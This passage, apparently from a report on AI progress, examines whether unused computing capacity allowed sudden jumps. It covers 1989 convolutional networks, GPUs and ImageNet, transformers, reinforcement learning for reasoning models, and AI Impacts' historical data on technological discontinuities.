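The data may have been the hardest part to replace. The Lugano group could make new digits by deforming old ones, because a slightly slanted 7 is still a 7, but no similar method could produce a thousand kinds of object from a few pictures. ImageNet also persuaded people in a way the earlier wins hadn't. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest.

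To judge the training techniques, we can go back further. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network on 7,291 handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 weights, took three days to train on a Sun workstation, and got 102 of 2,007 test digits wrong. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and ran it on a laptop, where training took 90 seconds. The original digits were lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size. The rebuilt network made 82 errors, and Karpathy then tried modern methods on it without making it any bigger:

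| Change | Errors in 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 method, rebuilt | 82 |
| Modern way of measuring the loss | 87 |
| Modern way of adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Training images shifted by a pixel | 43 |
| Dropout, with negative sums set to zero | 32 |

Each row includes the changes above it. Modern methods cut the errors by about 60 per cent, but training with them on the 1989 workstation would have taken almost twelve days instead of three. Some of the workstation's capacity had therefore been wasted, though much less than in the case of the FFT. Karpathy expected better methods to add little more on a network that small, and thought further progress would need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

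More data also helped. With 50,000 images instead of 7,291, the network made 54 errors using the original method and 24 with every improvement combined. But the workstation would have needed about three months to train on the larger set with the original method, because Karpathy's run went through the images 100 times, processing about 30 times as many examples as in 1989.

The experiment probably overstates what was possible in 1989. Karpathy measured each change on the same 2,007 test digits, which favors changes that happen to suit those digits. The changes also came out of decades of trial and error on much faster machines, a problem that applies to Stockfish's tuning too. The experiment also shows how little a GPU would have helped with the networks of that time. One of Nvidia's fastest data-center GPUs ran slower than Karpathy's laptop, probably because the network was too small to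 use much of the GPU's capacity.

I think more than one ingredient was missing, and the evidence puts them in a rough order. Better techniques alone would have improved small networks in 1989. Large networks also needed hardware tens of times faster than an ordinary processor, which programmers could use only after 2007, and a million labeled photographs, which nobody had before 2009.

### The hardware lottery

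Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of the day, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which lost out at first and succeeded later. Ordinary processors fetch numbers from memory through a single narrow channel, so they are poorly suited to multiplying large matrices. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers also worked in Lisp and Prolog, which suited programs made of logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, agrees that the available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced the field.

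The 2005 experiments are good evidence for the idea. Steinkraus and colleagues started with the graphics card and asked which methods would run well on it. They rejected support vector machines, then among the strongest methods for recognizing digits, and decision trees, because both fetch too much data from memory. They kept neural networks because these suited the chip.

But the lottery can't be the whole explanation. Rival methods could use GPUs too. In 2011 a team from Amsterdam trained a support vector machine on a GPU for the ImageNet contest, and its error rate in the main task was 31.0 per cent, well behind Xerox. Large networks could also be trained on ordinary processors, given enough of them. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections in three days on 1,000 of Google's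 machines, with 16,000 processor cores. Few other organizations could have done that. A year later *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* matched the size of Google's network with a few computers full of GPUs.

Hooker accepts that nobody can test the idea properly, since that would mean rerunning the history of AI with different chips. But if it is even partly right, it weakens the overhang argument, because a new method can use convertible capacity only if somebody happens to have mass-produced a suitable chip for another purpose. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognizing images that runs poorly on chips specialized for matrix multiplication. The large stock of AI chips is much less useful for such a method than its total computing power suggests.

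### How quickly researchers and companies switched

Sze and colleagues count 4 ImageNet entrants using GPUs in 2012 and 110 in 2014. These must be entries rather than teams, since only 36 teams took part in 2014, submitting 123 entries. On that basis, 89 per cent of the 2014 entries used GPUs. The four in 2012 may have come from just one or two teams, because Toronto submitted several entries.

Other teams caught up with AlexNet's results within a year. Of the 18 teams in the main task in 2013, nine had an error rate below 16.4 per cent. The Oxford team cut its error rate from 27.0 to 15.2 per cent, and the Amsterdam team from 29.6 to 14.3. Andrew Howard, entering as a one-person consulting firm, reached 13.6. The method was easy to copy because the Toronto team had described it in a paper and gaming graphics cards were cheap. Free software soon made it easier. At least three of the 2014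 teams cited Caffe, a library for training convolutional networks released in 2013 by Yangqing Jia, a Berkeley student.

This is faster than anything in the history of the FFT or public-key cryptography, but the contestants were experts with a shared dataset and an exact score to beat, and none of them had to persuade a customer. A hospital or factory that wanted to use the same networks needed its own labeled pictures.

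Speech recognition switched to deep learning slightly earlier than vision. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a deep network had cut the share of words a system got wrong in telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Companies moved into vision soon after AlexNet. Google bought the Toronto team's small company in 2013 and won the ImageNet contest the next year, when Microsoft, Samsung, Lenovo and Adobe also had people on competing teams. In 2015 Microsoft's ResNet had an error rate of 3.57 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person. The organizers ended the contest after 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25 per cent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

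Much of the improvement came from larger networks and longer training. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, increasing more than 300,000-fold. Cheaper chips could account for only perhaps a five- or tenfold increase. Most of the rest came from using more chips for longer.

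AlexNet's two graphics cards cost roughly a thousand dollars, so any large company could have spent thousands of times as much on a network in 2012. Companies took years to use that spare capacity because they first had to see that bigger networks were worth the money, and engineers had to learn how to divide one network among hundreds of chips. By about 2016 companies were also buying chips designed for neural networks, so AI developers no longer depended on hardware whose development gamers had paid for.

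## Transformers and reasoning models: hardware already bought for AI

By 2017 Google, Facebook and a few other companies owned many GPUs bought to run neural networks, so a better kind of network could run on them without conversion. Two advances have benefited from this: the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017, and the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024.

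### Why recurrent networks underused the chips

Before 2017 the best translation programs were mostly recurrent networks. These read a sentence one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and keep a running summary of the sentence so far, typically a list of several hundred numbers. At each step the network multiplies the summary by a grid of weights, W, and mixes in the next token:

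summary(t) = f(W · summary(t − 1) + U · token(t))

Step 50 can't begin until step 49 finishes. If the summary has 512 numbers, W has 262,144 weights, and the multiplication needs about half a million FLOPs. A P100, the data-center GPU that Nvidia released in 2016, can do that in about a twentieth of a microsecond. Its 3,584 processors then have no more work on that sentence until the next step.

Programmers got around this by running many sentences side by side. But training has to store every intermediate summary for the backward pass, so only a few long texts fit in the chip's memory at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, gave this as the main reason to drop recurrence.

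Two rival designs, ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S, addressed the same problem with convolution, which handles all positions in a sentence at once. But each convolution covers only a few neighboring tokens, so the number of operations needed to connect two words grows with the distance between them.

### How attention handles every position at once

A transformer computes three short lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value, instead of keeping a running summary. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token in the sentence, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It then turns the scores into percentages and uses them as weights to average all the values.

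In the sentence "The cup fell off the table and it broke", the scores for "it" might be 3 for "cup", 1 for "table" and 0 for the other seven words. The percentages are proportional to e raised to the score, so "cup" gets e³/(e³ + e + 7), or 67 per cent, "table" gets 9 per cent and the others get about 3 per cent each. The new list for "it" therefore comes mostly from "cup". Training adjusts the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody has to write rules about pronouns.

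Within a layer, no token's update depends on another's, so the program can stack the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V and update the whole sentence together:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Softmax turns scores into percentages, and d is the length of a query. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If a query and a key each consist of 64 random numbers of typical size 1, the sum of their products has a typical size of 8, which is √64. Scores that large can give one token nearly 100%, and small changes to the network's weights then have almost no effect, so the network learns very slowly.

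Transformers compute attention scores with a matrix multiplication, QKᵀ, the operation GPUs do best. Vaswani and colleagues considered another scoring method that takes about as many operations in theory, but chose this one because fast matrix multiplication code already existed. Steinkraus's group had likewise adapted its method to the GPU in 2005.

The full design runs eight sets of attention side by side in each layer, then passes every token through the same small network. It adds a signal for each token's position, since attention alone would give the same result for a shuffled sentence. For a 50-token sentence, attention takes about 1.3 million multiplications, compared with 13 million for the recurrent step. But the small networks add about 100 million, so the advantage comes mainly from doing the work in parallel. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs to score,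 so attention requires much more computation for long texts.

A transformer can read its input tokens in parallel, but it generates text one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. Training is also parallel. The correct output is already known, and the program can hide later tokens by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, so the model can learn from every position in one pass.

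### Twelve hours on eight chips

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight P100s. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days. They measured translations with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's short word sequences match those of human translators. The table compares them with earlier systems, including an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks:

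| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOPs | English–French BLEU | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google, recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (Facebook) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

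In English–German translation, the smaller transformer beat both rival single models with a third to a seventh of their computation. In English–French, the smaller transformer did worse than both, but the larger one beat them with about a sixth of their computation.

The gain looks bigger when measured in GPU-days. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), the ConvS2S paper, reports about 37 days of training on eight GPUs for its own English–French model, and six days on 96 GPUs for GNMT. That is about 296 and 576 GPU-days, compared with 28 for the larger transformer. But the transformer was trained on P100s, which were newer and faster chips, so some of the difference came from hardware.

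AlexNet's two GTX 580 cards could do about 3 trillion FLOPs a second at peak, so they could have trained the smaller transformer in about twelve days at best, or perhaps a month at realistic speeds. A well-equipped laboratory therefore had enough computing power to train it by 2011.

The transformer depended on several methods developed between 2014 and 2016. Researchers first added attention to recurrent translation models in 2014. Adam, the method used to adjust the transformer's weights during training, dates from the same year. Residual connections, which let information skip layers, followed in 2015, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers in each layer to a steady size, in 2016. All of these methods had existed for about a year when Google combined them.

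### From translation to ChatGPT

The design soon spread beyond translation. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT, a transformer with 117 million weights. OpenAI had trained it for a month on eight GPUs to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly trained it further on tasks such as answering questions. That October Google released BERT, which was trained to fill in blanks in text, and let anyone download the trained weights. By October 2019, 28 months after the transformer paper, Google was using BERT to interpret about one in ten English searches in the United States.

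OpenAI's models grew from 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2, released in February 2019, to 175 billion in GPT-3, released in May 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly 14,000 times as many as the larger translation model of 2017. The chips had improved only a little in three years, so nearly all of the increase came from using more of them for longer.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, recalls that the GPT-3 paper met "no fanfare and much scoffing" because such a large increase in size seemed to have produced only modest gains on standard tests. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, reached a far wider public. It used a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers, and anyone could type questions to it on a web page.

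According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased the computation for this kind of training about a millionfold between the first GPT and GPT-4, "doing more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales". The transformer's most important property was therefore that it kept getting better as companies spent more on it, which the 2017 translation scores could not show.

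### The money nobody had spent

Two months after the GPT-3 paper, Jones (2020) argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that companies could already build a far more powerful system than any that existed. This was "overhang" in the scale-up sense, since the unused capacity was money that companies had not yet spent.

Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. A billion dollars for a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would have been about 1 per cent of the three companies' combined annual budget for these.

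Computing could also have been much cheaper. Jones calculated that at list prices, a petaFLOPS-day (10¹⁵ FLOPs a second for a day) cost about $1,000 on a V100, Nvidia's data-center GPU of the time. The same nominal amount cost about $25 on a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti. GPT-3 needed about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost $3.6 million on the V100 and $90,000 on the gaming card. Jones didn't think anyone could get near the lower figure, since other bottlenecks would probably get in the way.

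Jones's post listed several obstacles to building much larger models. A thousandfold larger model would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, although Jones thought the world's books alone could supply that. Connecting 500,000 chips is much harder than connecting 500. GPT-3's chips came to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales, so a single model a hundred times larger would have used up a whole quarter's supply. A large part of this overhang was therefore money to buy chips that Nvidia had yet to make.

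In a post, Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close. Jones agreed, called the post "pretty 'shrill'", and said that persuading people with large budgets had been much harder than expected. Jones still believed that AI projects could run at far larger budgets.

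Branwen's explanation, given in the comments, was that the Google Brain team was too focused on products to make expensive speculative bets, while DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, thought that general intelligence would need many separately invented parts. In Branwen's view, only OpenAI's leaders really believed that size was enough. By 2022, Branwen wrote, both Google teams had moved a long way toward scaling. GPT-4 brought the hundredfold increase, but OpenAI did not release it until March 2023, more than two and a half years after Jones's post.

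Once companies were convinced, they could draw on a large chip industry. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and could switch to AI designs fairly easily. It says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but the doubling time it gives elsewhere, seven months, implies less than 200-fold growth. By the spring of 2026, six years after Jones described unspent capacity, demand had outrun supply and the rent for four-year-old H100s was rising.

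### Language models on old machines

A small enough transformer will run on very old hardware. In December 2024 the company EXO Labs adapted a short program by Andrej Karpathy to run on a Windows 98 computer with a 350 MHz Pentium II processor. A language model with 260,000 weights generated about 39 tokens a second, faster than most people read, and one with 15 million weights generated about one a second. These models can generate simple children's stories.

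The test shows that a home computer of the late 1990s could have run a program that writes coherent sentences, but not that anyone could have made the program then. Training takes about six FLOPs per weight for each token of text, so training the 15-million-weight model on a billion tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Writing one token a second takes about 30 million FLOPs a second, and at that speed training would take about 95 years. A big computer center of the period could have trained the model much faster, but it would have lacked the training text, because much larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the stories these models learned from.

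A more informative test is how good a model could have been trained with an earlier year's computation. *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a 2026 report by the company Magic, comes close to this. Magic trained a model with about half of GPT-3's computation, for about $500,000. It predicted unfamiliar text as well as the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the version that had only learned to predict text), which took about 50 times as much computation to train. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the strongest openly available models of 2026. The saving in computation was 45-fold on research papers, 48-fold on private computer code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning.

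In 2020, OpenAI thus used enough computation to train a model comparable to a leading open model of 2026, if it had known how. In this report's terms, most of that computation was wasted capacity.

Even so, OpenAI might not have been able to build such a model in 2020. Its chips had less memory and slower connections than the ones Magic used, and much of the best training text, including text written by other models, didn't exist yet. Finding the right training method also takes many experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs made up a minority of spending on research computing at each of three companies that train language models.

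### Training a model to reason

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. It makes only a few passes through the network if it answers a hard mathematics question straight away, but thousands if it first writes out its working, called a chain of thought. Each pass can build on what the model has already written.

Early language models could produce some working when asked, but they often went wrong and seldom noticed. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes them better at it. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests. The model tries it several times, and the attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. The developer's program then changes the weights according to

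change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × gradient of the log probability of the attempt

where the gradient is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, so the average reward is 0.25. The program pushes each correct attempt up with a strength of 0.75 and each wrong one down with a strength of 0.25. After many thousands of problems, the model does more of whatever tends to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or giving up on an approach that isn't working. Nobody has to write model solutions.

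This method also needs a good model to start with. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward in the formula equals the average and the weights don't change. RL can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, so it complements the expensive first stage, pre-training.

RL is also an inefficient way to learn. A model may generate 10,000 tokens in one attempt and receive a single right-or-wrong signal, whereas pre-training gives it something to learn from at every token. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

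### What o1 gained

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. On that year's AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the improvement as an equivalent increase in pre-training computation. It fits a curve relating pre-training computation to test scores for OpenAI's models, then uses the curve to estimate how much GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much as GPT-4o used. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The extra training behind a reasoning model probably added less than 20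 per cent to the computation, so the gain was large. Epoch AI thinks it may exceed the gain from the transformer, which is consistent with the three- to sevenfold reduction in computation in the translation results.

One weakness of the estimates is that part of the gain comes from using more computation for each answer. In its Claude comparison, Epoch AI attributes about half the gain to better training and half to longer thinking. Ord thinks longer thinking mattered more for o1, whose chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the base model's. The method also helped much more with some tasks than others, and about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

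The hardware for reasoning models was in place for some time before the method was. GPT-4, a strong enough starting point, came out 18 months before o1, and OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. The delay was probably mostly the time it took to get the method to work.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the cheaper copies

On January 20, 2025, four months after o1's preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and a paper explaining how the company had trained it. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same AIME problems, against 79.2 for a newer version of o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

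Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning stage took 6 × 10²³ FLOPs and cost about $1 million. That much computation is about 20 per cent of what DeepSeek had used to pre-train the underlying model, and about twice what was used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

The next models needed even less compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1 after an RL stage of 140,000 H100-hours, which would cost $280,000 at $2 an hour. That was under 1 per cent of the compute used to pre-train the model Nvidia started from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion weights, went through 90 rounds of RL, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems. Epoch AI puts this at about 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The eight P100s that trained the first transformer in 2017 could have done that much arithmetic in about six days.

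Phi-4-reasoning's small RL stage does not mean the model could have been built in 2017, because its pre-training took more than 10,000 times as much computation. Nvidia and Microsoft also used the output of earlier reasoning models. Before RL, Nvidia trained its model on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini.

A group including researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington made a model called s1 without using RL, by training an existing 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples of reasoning by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 worth of computing at the same hourly price, and s1 got 57 per cent on the AIME problems. Such results show that a method can spread very cheaply once one organization has a strong model and makes its written reasoning available, but they provide little evidence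 of how much the first organization has to spend.

### How fast RL computation grew

The leading companies started by using very little computation for RL, then increased it quickly. OpenAI used about ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and released it four months after o1. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that raising spending on RL from $100,000 to $1 million was still enough for huge gains, because this was "a powerful new paradigm that is early on the scaling curve". Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that if RL computation kept growing at o3's pace, it would match total training computation within about a year.

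For at least one developer it happened sooner. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much computation on RL for Grok 4 as on pre-training. By February 2026 a smaller company had gone further, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, which says that the coding model's training after the first stage took more computation than pre-training its base. Here are the figures together:

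| Model | Released | RL computation as a share of pre-training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | about 1% | Ord |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 20% | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | under 1% | Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | under 0.01% | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | Ord |
| Composer 1.5 | by February 2026 | over 100%, including other later training | Cursor |

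Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL computation had grown about a millionfold since the first attempts, while the total cost of training had at most doubled. RL can't grow that much again for so little extra money, because the added cost depends on how much of the budget RL already takes. If it takes 1 per cent, ten times as much RL adds 9 per cent to the total cost. If it takes half, ten times as much multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord also calculated, from the slopes of OpenAI's published charts, that developers need 10,000 times more RL to get the improvement that users get from 100 times more computation per answer. Ord concluded that cheap gains from scaling up RL were nearly over.

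Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that these slopes came from a few points on charts without numbers, and that a better RL method can more than double the slope. Later evidence supports part of each view. Companies now spend heavily on RL. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the tasks and automatic checkers used to train models. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says the full process is moving out of reach of smaller groups, as pre-training did around the start of 2023.

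But total training computation hasn't grown enormously. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that this figure includes RL. For those models, the RL stage can't have used more than about 170 times as much computation as R1's. The largest Claude models may well have used more.

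Measuring pre-training loss can also distinguish the two stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a test of how well a model compresses text before any RL, with a lower loss being better. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

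Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from later training alone. This is close to a test of newer RL methods on an older model. The 2024 base model could support much better systems than OpenAI knew how to build when it trained that model.

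Pre-training progress has since sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

### Buying longer answers

The owner of a reasoning model can also use spare machines without further training, by letting the model think longer. In Ord's reading of the charts, using 100 times as much computation per answer raises a typical score on a hard test from about 20 to 80 per cent. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* puts the cost of running o3 at full effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 a puzzle.

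Training costs are spread over all of a model's users, but the cost of running the model recurs with every question. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Scoring 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, took 43 million tokens in April 2025. By that December it took 5 million, at about a third of the total cost.

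How much spare capacity a company can use this way depends on how much effort a model can apply before it stops improving. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the longest effort used in training from newer ones that keep improving far beyond it. With a newer model, a company can move thousands of chips to one hard problem within hours of the end of training and get results that no test during training had shown. In 2026, though, chips were scarce, so the company would have had to take them from paying customers or its own research.

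## How large the jumps were

The gains in these cases are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. The FFT cut the arithmetic needed to transform a thousand numbers a hundredfold, AlexNet lowered an error rate by nine percentage points, and o1 solved 74 per cent of a set of contest problems, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. Whether any of these was a jump depends on how fast the field was already improving.

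### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures jumps in years. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend, and its size as the number of years by which the progress came early. In its worked example, a technology stands at 600 units, has been improving by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between ten and a hundred years and large if it is longer. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly falls outside it.

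The best error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2 per cent in 2010, 25.8 per cent in 2011 and, with AlexNet, 16.4 per cent in 2012. The error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

However, cutting the error rate by one percentage point is harder when the rate is already low. Going from 2 per cent to 1 means eliminating half the remaining mistakes, which is much harder than going from 50 to 49. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore uses two other scales. One is logarithmic, so each halving of the error rate counts as one unit. The other is the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of photographs a program labels for each mistake. AlexNet raised that number from 3.9 to 6.1.

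| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the error rate | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years. None reaches the ten years that would make it a moderate discontinuity.

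The earlier trend consists of only two points. A straight line fits any two points on any scale, so the data can't show which scale is right or how much results vary from year to year. On the raw error rate, AlexNet would have been 5.7 years early if the best team of 2010 had scored one percentage point better, and 1.8 years early if it had scored one point worse. The calculation is good enough to show that the jump was worth a few years, not decades, but I wouldn't use it for more than that.

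The jump felt bigger at the time. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reprints a 2013 email about the result in which Yann LeCun wrote, "The entire CV [computer vision] community was stunned." Part of the surprise was probably that progress also sped up afterwards. The winning error rate fell by 4.7 percentage points in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014, twice the pace before AlexNet.

The measure also makes jumps look small in fast-moving fields. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months. A laboratory that suddenly used 10,000 times as much as anyone else would have been about 13 doublings ahead, or less than four years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts wouldn't count that as even a moderate discontinuity.

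### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts ran the same calculation on many other technologies. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends (the post's own summary counts 38). The team found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. These are the sizes that AI Impacts gives:

| Event | What it improved | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
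| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
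| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps involve a threshold, most clearly the 1919 flight. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the Atlantic in about 16 hours, four times as fast as the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record for a liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But its range was far short of the 1,600 miles needed. Once an airplane could fly that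 far, sixteen years of steady improvement in airplane speed showed up all at once in the record for crossing the Atlantic.

Missiles had an even sharper threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must start out extremely fast, at about 7,000 knots by Grace's rough estimate. The record for delivering a payload was then about 300 knots, so the first rocket to get across had to advance the record by hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace points out that someone watching the trends could have predicted this, because rockets were improving faster than airplanes and the speed they would need was known. Nuclear weapons also have a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, but they depended on new physics and an enormous budget as well.

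The size of the telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took over a week to carry a letter of any length, so the ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts used a 140-character message and found a jump equal to more than two thousand years of progress, but it would have found no jump with a long report.

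The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun don't seem to have crossed any threshold. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a huge ship was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, could shoot 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one. It was inaccurate and wore out its barrels, and Grace suspects that engineers could have built something like it for some time but had no reason to, which would make it a case of unused capacity.

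The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier ships. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison were growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

Some famous inventions produced no large jump. The price of books fell sharply after the printing press, but it had fallen about as much shortly before, probably because paper had replaced parchment. US syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin was in wide use. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its time, but the data are doubtful.

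Jumps were much more common in product features that are good to have but aren't the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts' 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 discontinuities of more than ten years, while its other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six of those 22 tracked how well a product did its main job, and AI Impacts found only two discontinuities among them, neither of them large. A possible reason is that people work hardest on what matters most, so they make improvements as they become available and few pile up. Grace raises this as an open question.

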